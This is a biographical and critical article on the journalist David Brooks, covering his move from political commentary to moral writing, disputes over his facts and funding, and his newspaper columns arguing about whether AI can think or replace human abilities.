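# David Brooks: from political journalism to moral commentary on technology

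## Career: from Chicago crime reporter to Times columnist and Atlantic writer

David Brooks (born 1961) is a Canadian-born American journalist who wrote an opinion column for The New York Times from September 2003 to January 2026 and now writes for The Atlantic. He became known as a conservative commentator on American politics. Over time his interest shifted to moral formation, or how habits, institutions, examples and relationships shape a person's character and desires. Since 2023 he has also written about artificial intelligence from this perspective. He usually discusses large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

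Brooks has a degree in history and no technical background in AI. His views on AI reach a large public because he already had a large readership as a political columnist. According to Washingtonian's June 2026 profile, *Why David Brooks Is (Mostly) Done With Politics*, he wrote some 2,000 columns for the Times and has been a commentator on the PBS News Hour, American public television's evening news programme, for nearly 25 years. He also travels about 200 days a year for speeches and appearances, according to the profile. One of his spring 2026 lectures at Yale had drawn 829,000 online views by early June, according to his interview for Yale Alumni Magazine's *Talking shop*.

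### From Chicago to The Weekly Standard

Brooks grew up in New York and the Philadelphia suburbs and studied history at the University of Chicago. In his final year, he wrote a parody for a student publication about the opulent life of William F. Buckley Jr., the founder of the conservative magazine National Review, who was due to speak on campus. The parody described evenings "reserved for extended bouts of name-dropping", and Brooks added a note saying he really just wanted a job. When Buckley came to speak, he asked whether Brooks was in the audience and offered him a job.

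After graduating in 1983, Brooks covered the police for Chicago's City News Bureau, a local news agency that the city's two big newspapers owned jointly. He has said that the crime beat pushed him to the right. In 1984 he reminded Buckley of the offer and became an intern at National Review. He then spent time at the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, and reviewed films for The Washington Times.

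The Wall Street Journal hired him in 1986 to edit its book reviews. From 1990 to 1994 he wrote for its opinion pages from Brussels, covering Europe, Russia, the Middle East and South Africa. He then joined The Weekly Standard, a new magazine run by neoconservatives, the wing of the American right most willing to use military power abroad. Its first issue appeared in September 1995, though some biographies date its launch to 1994.

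In 2000 Brooks published *Bobos in Paradise*, a comic portrait of an upper class that combined the idealism of the 1960s with the self-interest of the 1980s. He began his PBS commentary in 2001. Biographies credit him with between five and seven books, and the website of the interviewer Charlie Rose lists six by title.

### The Times column

In 2003 Gail Collins, who ran the Times editorial page, was looking for a conservative who understood how liberals think to succeed the columnist William Safire. She later told Christopher Beam of New York magazine that she wanted someone who would not make Times readers "shriek and throw the paper out the window", and that Brooks was perfect.

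Brooks had doubts about taking the Times column. On the train to New York to meet the publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, he kept telling himself to say no. "Instead, I just had a failure of courage and said yes," he told Washingtonian. Readers reacted angrily. Brooks told Beam that the first six months were miserable and that he had never before been hated on such a scale.

Brooks now thinks the Times column was a poor fit from the start. The space was tight, and he found it hard to be certain about enough things to fill two columns a week.

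### From student socialist to the edge of the Democratic Party

Collins had hired Brooks as a conservative, but by 2021 he placed himself among the Democrats. This was his second political shift. As an undergraduate, he argued for socialism in a televised debate with Milton Friedman, the free-market economist and Nobel laureate. Brooks recalls that he would make a point and Friedman would destroy it in two sentences. The debate did not immediately change his views.

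When Brooks first read Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who defended inherited institutions against attempts to redesign society from first principles, he "completely despised" him. He took five to seven years to change his mind, and Burke has been his constant reference point ever since. When an interviewer suggested that he was not a real conservative, Brooks conceded that he wasn't if that meant backing Republican candidates or treating tax cuts as the answer to everything. He said he belonged to an older tradition that included Burke and Alexander Hamilton.

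Brooks moved away from the Republican Party gradually. In 2006 he imagined a centrist third party modelled on the politics of Senators John McCain and Joe Lieberman, and in 2007 he urged Republicans to drop the small-government conservatism of Barry Goldwater and Ronald Reagan. He openly admired Barack Obama and lost friends on the right because of it, and he turned against Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign. In December 2021 he wrote that he stood "on the rightward edge of the leftward tendency", meaning the moderate wing of the Democratic Party. By 2024 he was rooting for the Democrats about 70 percent of the time.

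By his own account, Brooks has changed his party label much more than his philosophy. In 2026 he told Yale Alumni Magazine that he had moved a little left on economics, because "our problem now is inequality", and a little right on social values, because Americans had lost a shared moral order and could no longer trust one another without it. He still presents himself to Yale students as a conservative, so that they will have met "a living person who really likes Edmund Burke".

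In an Atlantic essay, *I Should Have Seen This Coming*, Brooks also tried to explain where the movement he joined went wrong. He sorted the young right of the 1980s into conservatives, who read Burke and Friedman, and reactionaries, who "just wanted to shock the left". The Outside the Beltway blog post *Brooks Writes a Paragraph…* accepts that outline as a start but objects to his claim that the left "made it easy for them" by purging conservatives from universities and lecturing everyone else. The blogger doubts that the purge happened and would rather blame the reactionaries and the Republicans who could have stopped them but did not.

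### Iraq

Brooks changed his mind about the Iraq war, but it took him a long time. Before the 2003 invasion he argued for military intervention and expected, as many others did, that Iraqis would greet American and British troops as liberators. In 2005 he attacked Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, for accusing the Bush administration of falsifying its intelligence. The columnist Jonathan Chait called the attack "witheringly condescending". Five years into the war Brooks still thought that the decision to invade had been right and that Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, had botched the execution.

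He gave that position up in 2015, writing that the decision to go to war was "a clear misjudgment" and that he was among those who had made it. He also asked whether toppling Saddam Hussein had opened up human development in Iraq and the Arab world. He wrote that he would have said yes in 2004 and no in 2006, and that his answer in 2015 was "yes and no, but mostly no".

Brooks continued to reject the idea that political pressure had cooked the evidence on Iraqi weapons. He called it a "fable" and cited the Robb-Silberman report, the findings of an official commission on the prewar intelligence. He argued that the intelligence was wrong and that the lesson was "the need for epistemological modesty", meaning that people should remember how little they can know about a complicated world before they act on it. This lesson is very Burkean, and Brooks, as an admirer of Burke, might have been expected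 to draw it before the invasion.

By 2026 Brooks was blunter, telling Washingtonian that his support for the war was "the biggest error in judgment of my career". He had first blamed Rumsfeld's management, then the decision to go to war, and finally his own judgment.

Truthdig's *For NYT's David Brooks, a Long-Overdue Goodbye*, a hostile review of his whole career, accuses Brooks of retreating from old positions without ever quite admitting that he was wrong. On Iraq, this seems too strong given what he wrote in 2015. It better fits his farewell column, where he wrote that the war "shattered America's confidence in its own power". Truthdig complains that this sentence doesn't say who decided to invade.

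### Leaving the Times

The Atlantic announced on 29 January 2026 that it had hired Brooks as a staff writer. On the same day, Yale University (2026) named him to a new Presidential Senior Fellowship at its Jackson School of Global Affairs, starting on 1 February. The fellowship lasts five years, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A pundit's next act*.

The tributes suggest how far he had already moved from ordinary political commentary. In notes quoted in TheWrap's *David Brooks Joins The Atlantic After 22 Years*, The Atlantic's editor, Jeffrey Goldberg, called him "America's best pop sociologist", and Kathleen Kingsbury, the Times opinion editor, wrote that his columns had been as much about sociology and moral philosophy as about politics. He had been moving in this direction since at least 2015, when Columbia Journalism Review's *The transformation of David Brooks* found him looking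 for a way to put the Christian idea of sin into secular terms for a mass readership.

His last column, "Time to Say Goodbye", opened with the joke that his work was done because he had promoted moderate conservatism so successfully that moderate Republicans now held power everywhere from the White House to the New York mayor's residence. He then described a "collective loss of faith" among Americans since 2003, in religion and in much else. He counted technology among the disappointments, because people had expected the internet to bring deep connection and it had brought "growing depression, enmity and loneliness" instead. He contrasted this with humanism, which he defined as "anything that upholds the dignity of each person", and he saw a humanistic renaissance already under way on university campuses.

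When Yale Alumni Magazine asked Brooks about his job change, he said that a newspaper columnist has to attend to what Trump did yesterday, while the problems he wanted to think about were "pre-political". He meant the lack of connection between people and the growing meanness of public life, which he thinks precede politics and help produce it. A magazine would also give him 8,000 words at a time. On a Times podcast quoted by Washingtonian, he said that 77 million people voted for Trump in 2024 and saw nothing morally disqualifying in him. He does not believe that could have happened fifty years earlier, and he infers "a loss of moral knowledge" that predates Trump.

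Brooks put the diagnosis differently at Harvard in February. According to Harvard Gazette's *How academia can help America heal* (2026), he traced populism to an educational "caste system" that carries graduates of a few elite universities to the top and holds back people without a degree, who then stop trusting experts and institutions. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different remedies, since moral teaching might help with lost moral knowledge but would do little to change who gets into elite universities.

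He has not given up politics altogether, since he still appears on PBS. His main new venture is The Permanent Questions, a weekly video podcast that The Atlantic produces with Yale. The Atlantic first promised it for spring 2026, and as late as June Brooks was "80 percent sure" that it would be called The Great Conversation. *David Brooks launches The Permanent Questions weekly video podcast* (Hayes, 2026) dates the launch to 16 September. The podcast's subjects include how to find a purpose and how thinking about one's own death changes the way one lives.

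Brooks's work at Yale also deals with technology. WSHU's notice for his first public lecture of the autumn, *David Brooks, "The Battle for America's Soul"*, describes how humanists responded to earlier waves of technology: "Bring us your new machines, but you will not turn us into machines." The lecture was about what a similar uprising would look like today.

### Critics and replies

The day after the announcement, The Nation published Chris Lehmann's *The Smug and Vacuous David Brooks Is Perfect for The Atlantic* (2026). Lehmann mainly objects that Brooks never treats the American right as a threat in itself. He argues that Brooks's columns always blame liberals for provoking the backlash with their snobbery. Lehmann quotes Brooks telling a debate audience after the 2016 election that many people voted for Trump because they felt that "tenured radicals along the coasts" looked down on them.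 Lehmann's complaint is the same as the one in Outside the Beltway, but much angrier.

Lehmann also told Washingtonian that Brooks blames culture for what economic inequality has done. The older columns offer good evidence for this. In "The Nature of Poverty", which Truthdig quotes at length, Brooks wrote that "the real barriers to mobility are matters of social psychology" and of relationships in the home and neighborhood. The criticism is less fair to the Brooks of 2026, who names inequality as the country's economic problem and attacks the elite universities for hoarding opportunity. But his proposed solution is still mostly moral, so he and Lehmann still disagree, though less than before.

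The most damaging item in Lehmann's article is an old fact-check, because anyone can follow the numbers. While at The Weekly Standard, Brooks wrote a report for The Atlantic contrasting liberal "blue" America, in Montgomery County, Maryland, with conservative "red" America, in Franklin County, Pennsylvania. Sasha Issenberg of Philadelphia magazine checked it in 2004. Brooks had used NASCAR and the QVC shopping channel as marks of red America, but Issenberg found that three of NASCAR's five biggest television markets were in blue states and that QVC took most of its revenue from blue states. Brooks's claim that a visitor to Franklin County could not spend more than $20 on a meal was also false.

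Brooks answered that he was writing comic sociology and that his generalizations "ring true". When Issenberg pressed him, Brooks accused the younger reporter of dishonest research. His defence has some merit for a humorous essay, but it is much weaker when a writer draws conclusions about the whole country from such contrasts. Brooks has continued to write this way about subjects that readers cannot easily check against their own experience.

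Truthdig finds the same weakness in Brooks's later work. In a 2017 column, he described taking a friend without a college education to a gourmet sandwich shop. He wrote that her face froze at the Italian names on the menu, so they went for Mexican food instead. He built an argument about class barriers on that look, apparently without asking her about it. Writing about the Women's March the same year, he used a Times colleague's report from Niles, Michigan, to suggest that women there would not have felt at home at a march. But according to Truthdig, the report quoted local women who shared the marchers' disgust at Trump's attitude toward women.

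Both critics bring up Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In November 2025 Brooks wrote a column playing down the public interest in the Epstein files. Weeks later a congressional committee released photographs from Epstein's estate showing Brooks at a 2011 event that Epstein also attended. Brooks said he had not known who Epstein was, and the Times defended his attendance as part of his job. The critics' better point is that the column did not disclose his attendance.

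Brooks told Washingtonian that some of this criticism is deserved and that nobody can do their best work writing a column essentially every two days. He also conceded "I screwed up" after a social media post in which he blamed inflation for an airport restaurant bill that was mostly for bourbon. He concedes less about his moralizing. He accepts that some people dislike public moralizing and that he can sound self-righteous, but he replies to those who think his own life disqualifies him from the subject that if only saints could discuss morality, "it'd be pretty quiet".

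Some readers have instead warmed to Brooks. In February 2026, a writer in the National Catholic Reporter admitted to dismissing him for years as too conservative and too comfortable with inherited assumptions, and to learning only slowly to appreciate him.

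## Books on character and the view of the person behind them

In *Bobos in Paradise*, Brooks described people largely through what they bought. Sasha Issenberg, in a 2004 fact-check for Philadelphia magazine titled *David Brooks*, called this habit the "Brooks Consumer Taste Fallacy", the belief that people are best understood by where they shop. In his books from 2011 onward, Brooks takes nearly the opposite view, that the best guide to a person is what he or she loves and that much of a person's character comes from other people.

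Signs of the change appeared early. For a 2001 Atlantic article, "The Organization Kid", Brooks interviewed Princeton students and found that they lacked "a vocabulary of virtue and vice", according to Columbia Journalism Review. He went back to comedy in *On Paradise Drive* (2004), about the fast-growing outer suburbs, and critics liked it much less than *Bobos*. In a Mediabistro interview from that time, *David Brooks on His New Book, His Old One*, he said "I just can't do this kind of book anymore" because readers now saw him as political and were less willing to play along.

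According to Washingtonian, Brooks also attributes the change to his 2013 divorce, which left him lonely and which he blames partly on having become "aloof, invulnerable, and uncommunicative" as he succeeded. The divorce cannot have started the change, because he published *The Social Animal* in 2011 and was teaching a Yale course called "Humility" by spring 2012. But it probably explains why his later books are much more personal.

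### The Social Animal: emotion before reason

*The Social Animal* grew out of the policy question of why so many teenagers drop out of high school when staying would plainly benefit them. In PBS NewsHour's *David Brooks From Spouses to Sofas Emotions Tell Us What to Value*, Brooks said policymakers are good at "stuff we can count" and bad at dealing with the emotions that drive behavior.

Brooks's central claim is that emotion is the basis of reason. Emotions tell people what to value, and people can't reason toward a goal until they value something. Most of this happens unconsciously. People can't choose their emotions, Brooks says, but they can educate them through literature, music and the company they keep. This idea introduces moral formation into his work. Colleges and the Marine Corps provide different forms of this emotional education.

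One of his examples is buying a sofa, which is hard because the shopper has to imagine it in a different room. Brooks advises studying the sofa, taking a nap or waiting until the next day, and only then following a gut feeling. He defends intuition that comes after study and a delay, rather than a first impulse.

The book follows an invented couple, Harold and Erica, from birth to death. Brooks (2011) introduced Harold in *Social Animal*, a New Yorker article published shortly before the book. Harold appears after several paragraphs of Brooks's old satire, which begin with a "Composure Class" of rich, fit people eating gelato at mountain resorts. The tone changes when Brooks writes that these achievers have had tutors for soccer and calculus, but nobody has helped them decide whom to marry or "what to love and what to despise".

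Brooks supports Harold's story with a great deal of research, but some of it is weaker evidence than he suggests. He reports that researchers in Minnesota could use children's attachment patterns at 42 months to predict with 77 percent accuracy who would finish high school. That figure means little without the graduation rate. If 77 percent of the children graduated, guessing that every child would graduate would be just as accurate. Even a strong prediction would not show that a secure bond caused children to graduate, since families with more money and time may find it easier both to form that bond and to help their children finish school.

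The same article contains an early comparison between minds and machines. At four, Harold insists that he is a tiger born on the sun, and Brooks writes, without giving evidence, that "no computer could blend" the concepts "I" and "tiger" into one. Chatbots can now write a tiger's autobiography, so the claim holds only if it is about having an "I".

Reviewers noticed that the science served a moral purpose. In The New York Times (2011), the philosopher Thomas Nagel called the book "really a moral and social tract". Brooks seems to have come to see his own interest as moral too. His assistant April Lawson told Columbia Journalism Review that after finishing the book he grew frustrated with the limits of what neuroscience could explain about people, including his own inner life.

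### The Road to Character: résumé and eulogy virtues

*The Road to Character* (2015) relies more on biography and theology than on brain science. Its main distinction is between résumé virtues and eulogy virtues. In a Times column quoted in *David Brooks on Eulogy Virtues*, Brooks describes résumé virtues as "the skills you bring to the marketplace". Eulogy virtues are the qualities people mention at a funeral, such as kindness, courage, honesty and faithfulness. Brooks argues that American culture trains people thoroughly in the résumé virtues but leaves them without the words to think about the eulogy virtues.

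Brooks believes that people build character by struggling against their own weaknesses. He needed a secular account of sin to explain this, and the evangelical pastor Timothy Keller suggested "disordered love". Someone who blabs a friend's secret at a party, for instance, has put the love of popularity above the love of friendship. The idea fits well with *The Social Animal*. If emotions assign value, as that book argues, a person can go wrong by valuing good things in the wrong order, and cleverness won't correct the mistake.

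One of the book's examples is Frances Perkins. The Forward's *The Road to David Brooks’ Character* recounts that Perkins witnessed the 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company in Manhattan, committed herself to government service and became the first woman in the US Cabinet. She found her purpose through the fire rather than by looking inward. Brooks contrasts lives like hers with the usual graduation message about following your passion, which he told Dartmouth's class of 2015 was "completely garbage advice".

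The Forward's reviewer was not sure how to turn "moral struggle against yourself" into a daily practice. America magazine's reviewer objected that the chapter on the Catholic activist Dorothy Day describes her conversion and her settlement houses but leaves out her love of the church and the strength she drew from the Eucharist. Putting religious ideas into secular terms loses something important here, because Day would have named that love and strength as the source of her character.

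### The Second Mountain and How to Know a Person

*The Second Mountain* (2019) moves from the individual's inner struggle to the ties between people. The first mountain is the climb toward success, reputation and independence. Many people reach the top and find it unsatisfying, or are knocked off by failure or bereavement. Brooks argues that they recover by committing themselves to something beyond their own advancement, and he names four such commitments: a vocation, a spouse and family, a philosophy or faith, and a community.

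He explained the reasoning a year earlier in Conversations with Tyler's *David Brooks on Youth, Morality, and Loneliness* (2018), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Brooks borrowed Rabbi Jonathan Sacks's distinction between a contract and a covenant. People make a contract for their own benefit, and it doesn't change who they are. A covenant, such as a marriage, is a promise that "transforms our identity", and the people who make it serve the relationship more than themselves.

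The book's example is a couple in Washington, Kathy Fletcher and David Simpson. Their son had a friend who often went hungry, so they had him over for meals. He brought friends, and the meals became a weekly dinner for a group of teenagers. When Brooks first visited and held out his hand, one of them told him that people there hugged instead.

Cowen pressed Brooks on the drawbacks of strong communities. He said that individualism helped to free women, and that a small study of the Amish found close community ties but only modest happiness. Brooks conceded much of the first point and said that feminism had needed an individualistic culture, but he objected that "every truth becomes false when you take it to its extreme". In response to the point about happiness, he cited rising loneliness and suicide, and later added that happiness research misses what novelists and composers know about joy.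 His doubt about happiness surveys is fair, though it applies equally to surveys of loneliness.

In the same conversation Brooks said that every person has a soul, a part with no weight, color, size or shape that gives each human being "infinite dignity". He said that without this idea he would find it hard to explain why slavery is wrong.

*How to Know a Person* (2023) is the most practical of the four books, and it partly answers The Forward's complaint. Brooks claims that paying attention to others is a skill people can learn, like carpentry. He contrasts "Diminishers", who make others feel small or unseen, with "Illuminators", whose curiosity makes others feel larger. The skills include asking open questions, listening with visible interest and not answering a friend's trouble with a story about one's own.

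Brooks describes having breakfast in a diner in Waco, Texas, with LaRue Dorsey, a 93-year-old retired teacher who struck him as a stern disciplinarian. Jimmy Dorrell, a pastor they both knew, came in, took her by the shoulders and told her he loved her. Her face lit up, and Brooks saw a side of her he had missed entirely. The story makes it plausible that how we attend to people changes what they reveal. It is weaker evidence that this kind of attention can be taught, because Dorrell, unlike Brooks, was an old friend of hers.

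The four books give a fairly consistent picture of a human being. Emotions set a person's aims, other people and institutions train those emotions, commitments give the person a distinct identity, and everyone needs to be seen by others. Reasoning skill is only a small part of this picture, and Brooks started from that premise when he began to write about AI.

### Weave and its donors

Brooks also tried to put these ideas into practice. In May 2018 he began work on Weave: The Social Fabric Project at the Aspen Institute, a think tank in Washington. He had come to see his own loneliness as a symptom of a national problem. Aspen Institute's *Weave* describes the project's purpose as repairing "broken social trust" by connecting, supporting and investing in local people who build community. Brooks calls these people "Weavers" and introduced them to Times readers in a February 2019 column.

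In March 2021, BuzzFeed News' *David Brooks’s Side Hustle Was Funded By Facebook And Jeff Bezos’s Father* reported that Aspen was paying Brooks a salary for his work on Weave and that he had not told his readers. Facebook had given Aspen $250,000 for Weave in December 2018. The largest donation to Weave listed in Aspen's 2018 report was more than $300,000 from Miguel Bezos, the father of Amazon's founder. Aspen would not say how much it paid Brooks.

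The Facebook money mattered because Brooks was writing about technology companies. In February 2021 he wrote a post for Facebook's corporate website praising its Groups feature and concluding that "it's not social media that's the problem" but the people who use it. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had not paid him for the post (*New York Times Columnist David Brooks Wrote A Blog Post*). BuzzFeed News' *Times Columnist David Brooks Told People To Join Nextdoor* reported that he had also urged television viewers in March 2020 to join Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, without mentioning that the company had given Weave $25,000.

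The New York Times said in *The Times Is Adding Disclosures About David Brooks's Outside Work* (2021) that Facebook had not paid Brooks and that he had played no part in soliciting its donation. In a statement quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Times faces culture clashes as business booms* (2021), the paper said that his managers had approved the paid position in 2018. The current opinion editors had not known about it and judged it a conflict of interest. Brooks resigned from the paid post but stayed on as a volunteer, and the Times began adding disclosures to his old columns.

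Brooks defended himself on the PBS NewsHour, saying that the arrangement "hasn't affected my journalism" and that "everything is public". The second statement was wrong, because Aspen had published donor figures only for 2018, and Facebook was not on that list. The reporting did not show that a donor had changed anything Brooks wrote, but readers could not judge that for themselves until they knew about the money.

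### Culture and economics

Weave treats isolation and distrust as problems that neighbors can do much to repair. Critics have long complained that Brooks approaches poverty and class the same way. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Social Animal* (2011) objected to the book's suggestion that the class divide is about "intelligence, deportment, and taste, not money or power". Matt Taibbi of Rolling Stone told Columbia Journalism Review that Brooks has one basic idea, that the poor behave badly and need to behave better. Jelani Cobb of The New Yorker said that public policy historically determined who had access to housing, and that writers who then announce that policy can't solve everything are granting "a kind of particular absolution".

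Brooks leans heavily toward cultural explanations, and told Cowen, "I'm a cultural determinist." In a later Atlantic essay, "How the Bobos Broke America" (quoted in emptywheel's *Why I’m Angry At David Brooks*), he wrote that educated professionals might not cause such bitter conflict if they only earned more than other people. He thought the damage came from "whiffs of 'smarter than'".

When Columbia Journalism Review asked about critics who think him too sheltered to write about the poor, Brooks said, "I would say they don't know anything about me." This does not answer Cobb. Brooks's account of school dropouts is a better reply. If finishing school pays and many students still leave, financial incentives cannot be the whole explanation, and a policy that only adjusts incentives will disappoint. That seems right, but a teenager may also leave because the family needs another wage now, and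 we cannot tell from Brooks's argument how often that happens.

Brooks's example of Perkins suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The fire changed her character, and she spent the rest of her career reforming labor law.

### The "very important person" statistic

Critics have also long said that Brooks handles facts loosely. A good test of this criticism is a statistic he used for years to show that Americans have become less humble. In *The Road to Character*, he wrote that 12 percent of high school seniors told Gallup in 1950 that they considered themselves a very important person, and that the figure was 80 percent by 2005.

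David Zweig, a former magazine fact-checker, traced the claim in Salon's *The facts vs. David Brooks* (2015). Gallup staff searched their archives and found no such poll. Brooks's publicist then conceded that the attribution to Gallup was wrong and sent Zweig a 2003 academic paper that compared teenagers' answers on a personality test. Zweig went through the paper with Cassandra Newsom, a co-author.

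| Detail | *The Road to Character*, first version | The study, according to Salon |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Gallup | University researchers |
| Earlier sample | 1950 | 1948 and 1954, Minnesota only |
| Later sample | 2005 | 1989, national |
| Respondents | High school seniors | Ninth graders, then 14- to 16-year-olds |
| Wording | "a very important person" | "I am an important person" |
| Later result | 80 percent | 80 percent of boys, 77 percent of girls |

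The most serious error is the date of the second survey. In *The Social Animal*, Brooks had placed it in the late 1980s, which was roughly right. Moving it to 2005 made the change look recent. When a television host read the passage aloud, a colleague held up a cellphone to show what was wrong with young people, but the increase had happened by 1989, before teenagers had smartphones or social media.

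The researchers also disputed his interpretation. The statement was one of several measuring "ego inflation", and scores on the full set rose only slightly. Robert Archer, another co-author, suggested that teenagers in the 1940s may have taken "important" to mean better than others, while those in 1989 took it to mean having worth. If so, part of the jump reflects a change in the word's meaning.

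The publicist replied that the "sociological trend is accurate" and that future printings would correct the passage. The revised passage no longer mentioned Gallup but dated the second survey to 2003, the year the paper came out. Zweig acknowledged that a separate 2003 study might exist, though Newsom knew of no comparable sample after 1989. Zweig also found an error in Brooks's use of a Pew survey. Brooks wrote that 51 percent of young people named fame as one of their own top goals, but the survey had asked what their generation wanted.

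Brooks has answered Issenberg's earlier fact-check more fully than Zweig's. He told Mediabistro that some of the writing in his article on red and blue America was "overly careless", but that Issenberg was "being picky" about the comic opening of a piece that was mostly straight and heavily checked. Outside the Beltway's *Brooks’ Boo-Boos* partly supported him, pointing out that Issenberg used figures for whole states to test claims about cities, which is a flaw. But the $20 dinner claim is still wrong, since the local Red Lobster had a $28.75 steak and lobster on its menu. Nor can Brooks defend the survey in *The Road to Character* as comic licence, because he offered it as evidence in a serious argument about moral decline.

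## New York Times columns on AI, 2023 to 2025

Brooks wrote about what machines cannot do in a February 2014 Times column, almost nine years before ChatGPT appeared. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran it as *What the computers cannot do* (2014). He predicted that computers would make a good memory, straight A's and rule-following less valuable. Enthusiasm, long-term discipline and a talent for organizing loose networks of people would become more valuable, as would the ability of "essentialists" to grasp the essence of one thing and combine it with the essence of something very different. His example was a child pretending to be a dog, which recalls the boy who was a tiger in *The Social Animal*.

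In *Our machine masters*, a column from later that year in Business Standard, Brooks marvelled at how well the music service Pandora matched his taste and reported the technology writer Kevin Kelly's view that the age of AI had arrived. The hostile blogger Yastreblyansky (2015) complained that half of a September 2015 column repeated the February 2014 one, with a new business book as its source.

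### Majoring in being human

In February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Brooks applied the same reasoning to the new systems in a column that The Salt Lake Tribune carried as *In an age of AI, major in being human*. It opens with an AI-generated picture that had won a first prize at the Colorado State Fair the previous summer. Brooks saw the backs of three singers on an opera stage, some squiggles that might be an audience, and a fantastical palace around them. He thought it looked cool at first and then "kind of lifeless". The technology writer L.M. Sacasas had felt the same, and found the picture less coherent the more closely he inspected it.

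Brooks concludes that AI art and prose lack an individual's passion, pain and experience. But he and Sacasas both knew how the picture had been made, and the judges had given it a prize. A better test would be to have people rate pictures without knowing which ones AI made.

The practical part of the column is advice to college students, who should look for classes that develop six skills:

- **A distinct personal voice.** AI often produces bureaucratic prose, so students should read writers as distinctive as George Orwell and Joan Didion and work out a style of their own.
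- **Presentation skills.** Brooks cites Tyler Cowen's prediction that AI will favor extroverts, who can show that they are more than another bot. He has in mind giving speeches and organizing gatherings.
- **A childlike talent for creativity.** The psychologist Alison Gopnik had noticed that GPT-3, an early large language model, veered from the banal to the nonsensical, while children find the spot in between.
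- **Unusual worldviews.** A system that predicts the next word is good at the conventional, so students should stock their minds with Stoicism, Thomism, Taoism and the like.
- **Empathy.** Machines can find patterns across populations but are poor at understanding the one person in front of them. Literature, drama, biography and history teach people to do this.
- **Situational awareness.** This is a feel for when to follow the rules, when to break them and how fast to move, and Brooks thinks people hold it partly in the body.

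Some of this advice has aged badly because it relies on the faults of one early model. Gopnik's remark was about GPT-3, and later models produce much less nonsense. Knowing about Thomism is also no longer rare, because a chatbot can produce a Thomist argument on request, but it can't hold that view and live by it for a student.

The advice about voice has held up better. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a self-reflection tool for AI users, describes a 2023 study in which AI made email replies more polished and more uniformly positive, but recipients trusted the sender less if they suspected AI had been used. Readers may care whether a person wrote to them even if a machine can imitate a personal style.

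Brooks ends by recalling his best teachers. He has forgotten most of what they taught, but he remembers how they handled evidence and admitted mistakes, and that he wanted to be like them. He says no bot can give a student that. This is moral formation by example, which explains how he could later predict that AI would be a fantastic tutor without expecting it to replace teachers.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

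Brooks's column of 13 July 2023, *‘Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed’*, is about hearing from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and someone Brooks could not easily dismiss. Brooks had recently become what he calls an "A.I. limitationist". He believed that AI would be an amazing tool but lacked understanding, emotions, desires, a body and the unspoken knowledge that people take for granted. He inferred that it would resemble earlier information revolutions and would not replace people or try to conquer the world. A 2018 essay by Hofstadter on the shallowness of Google Translate had pleased him because it seemed to support this view.

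Brooks called Hofstadter after learning that he had changed his mind. Hofstadter said that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of" him and that he was jittery almost every moment of the day.

Hofstadter defines intelligence as the ability to find the essence of a complex situation, which people mostly do by analogy. If a columnist hears that you skipped his column and says he never wanted you to read it anyway, you think "sour grapes", ignoring nearly every detail and keeping what matters. Hofstadter said AI could not do this reliably two years earlier but now did so all the time. He saw no good reason to deny that AI thinks if it performs these tasks sensibly. He also holds that consciousness accompanies thinking and comes in degrees, from the bee to the dog to the adult human, so he expected that people would soon have to grant that machines have some of it.

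This directly challenged the 2014 column, in which Brooks had named grasping the essence of things as a skill computers struggled with.

Brooks replied that the bots were "piggybacking on human thought". He argued that from infancy people build models of the world out of love, loss and moral failure. Much of the resulting wisdom stays unconscious, but some becomes language, which AI recombines without having had the experience. This describes well how differently people and machines learn, but it doesn't show that the machine isn't thinking, because two minds could develop the same ability in different ways. Brooks more or less admits this when he allows that AI may be "an intelligence of some kind", in some ways faster and better than ours.

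Brooks wrote that Hofstadter's words on the call "shook me" and that he still held the limitationist view, though "a lot less fervently than I did last week". He said that uncertainty made him defensive, and that he wanted to build a wall around the emotional core of the self and declare that no machine would ever replicate it. He also says that part of the appeal of limitationism is comfort, which is relevant to reading his other columns on AI.

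Brooks was still unsure in November. In *The fight for the soul of AI* (Oman Observer, 2023), he called it "literally unknowable" whether AI was leading to heaven or hell and said his attitude shifted with his mood. He liked that OpenAI's founders had distrusted commercial firms, and he called the result, a for-profit company under a nonprofit board, a "fruitful contradiction".

### The case that AI will stay a tool

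By the summer of 2024 Brooks's confidence had returned. In his column of 31 July, *Many People Fear A.I. They Shouldn’t*, he says he is optimistic because AI will be less powerful than its evangelists think. The argument has five steps:

1. People fear that machines will overtake them because they picture the mind as a computer.
2. That picture is wrong. The mind evolved to love, to move through nature, to pursue goodness and to create meaning, and neuroscientists say they don't know how people think.
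3. AI works only with ideas that people have already put into language, which it synthesizes into plausible words and images.
4. It therefore lacks consciousness, understanding, self-awareness, emotions, moral sentiments, agency and a worldview based on a lifetime of experience. Brooks adds three weaknesses from Angus Fletcher, a scholar at Ohio State University, who argued that AI struggles with cause and effect, is no master of narrative and has trouble comprehending time.
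5. AI is therefore a different and narrower intelligence, "an ally and not a rival", and will end up as a useful tool that frees people to be more human.

The second step supports the argument less than Brooks thinks. If nobody knows how people think, Brooks can't promise that no one will ever build a machine that thinks like a person, any more than a technologist can promise to build one. The last step also needs more argument, because a machine might lack a childhood, a body and every feeling on the list and still do most of what people do for a living.

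Axel Ahlqvist made this second point in an online critique of the column. Ahlqvist mainly objects that Brooks says AI will never replace human intelligence but names no testable ability that AI will never have. Employers pay for output rather than experience, so an unconscious system with all of a person's measurable abilities could still take that person's job. Ahlqvist also asks what could permanently prevent AI from matching human intelligence, since evolution produced that intelligence and scientists with enough computing power might simulate a brain or evolution itself.

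The objection is mostly right. Fletcher's point about cause and effect is testable in principle, but Brooks gives no task that would settle it and describes only what AI struggled with at the time. Ahlqvist's argument from evolution is strong against the word "ever", though it doesn't establish when such a machine might arrive. Ahlqvist's proposed test is less convincing. Ahlqvist compares ChatGPT's accurate answer to the question "What are you?" to an elephant using a mirror to find a mark on its body, but the developers could have trained ChatGPT to give that answer.

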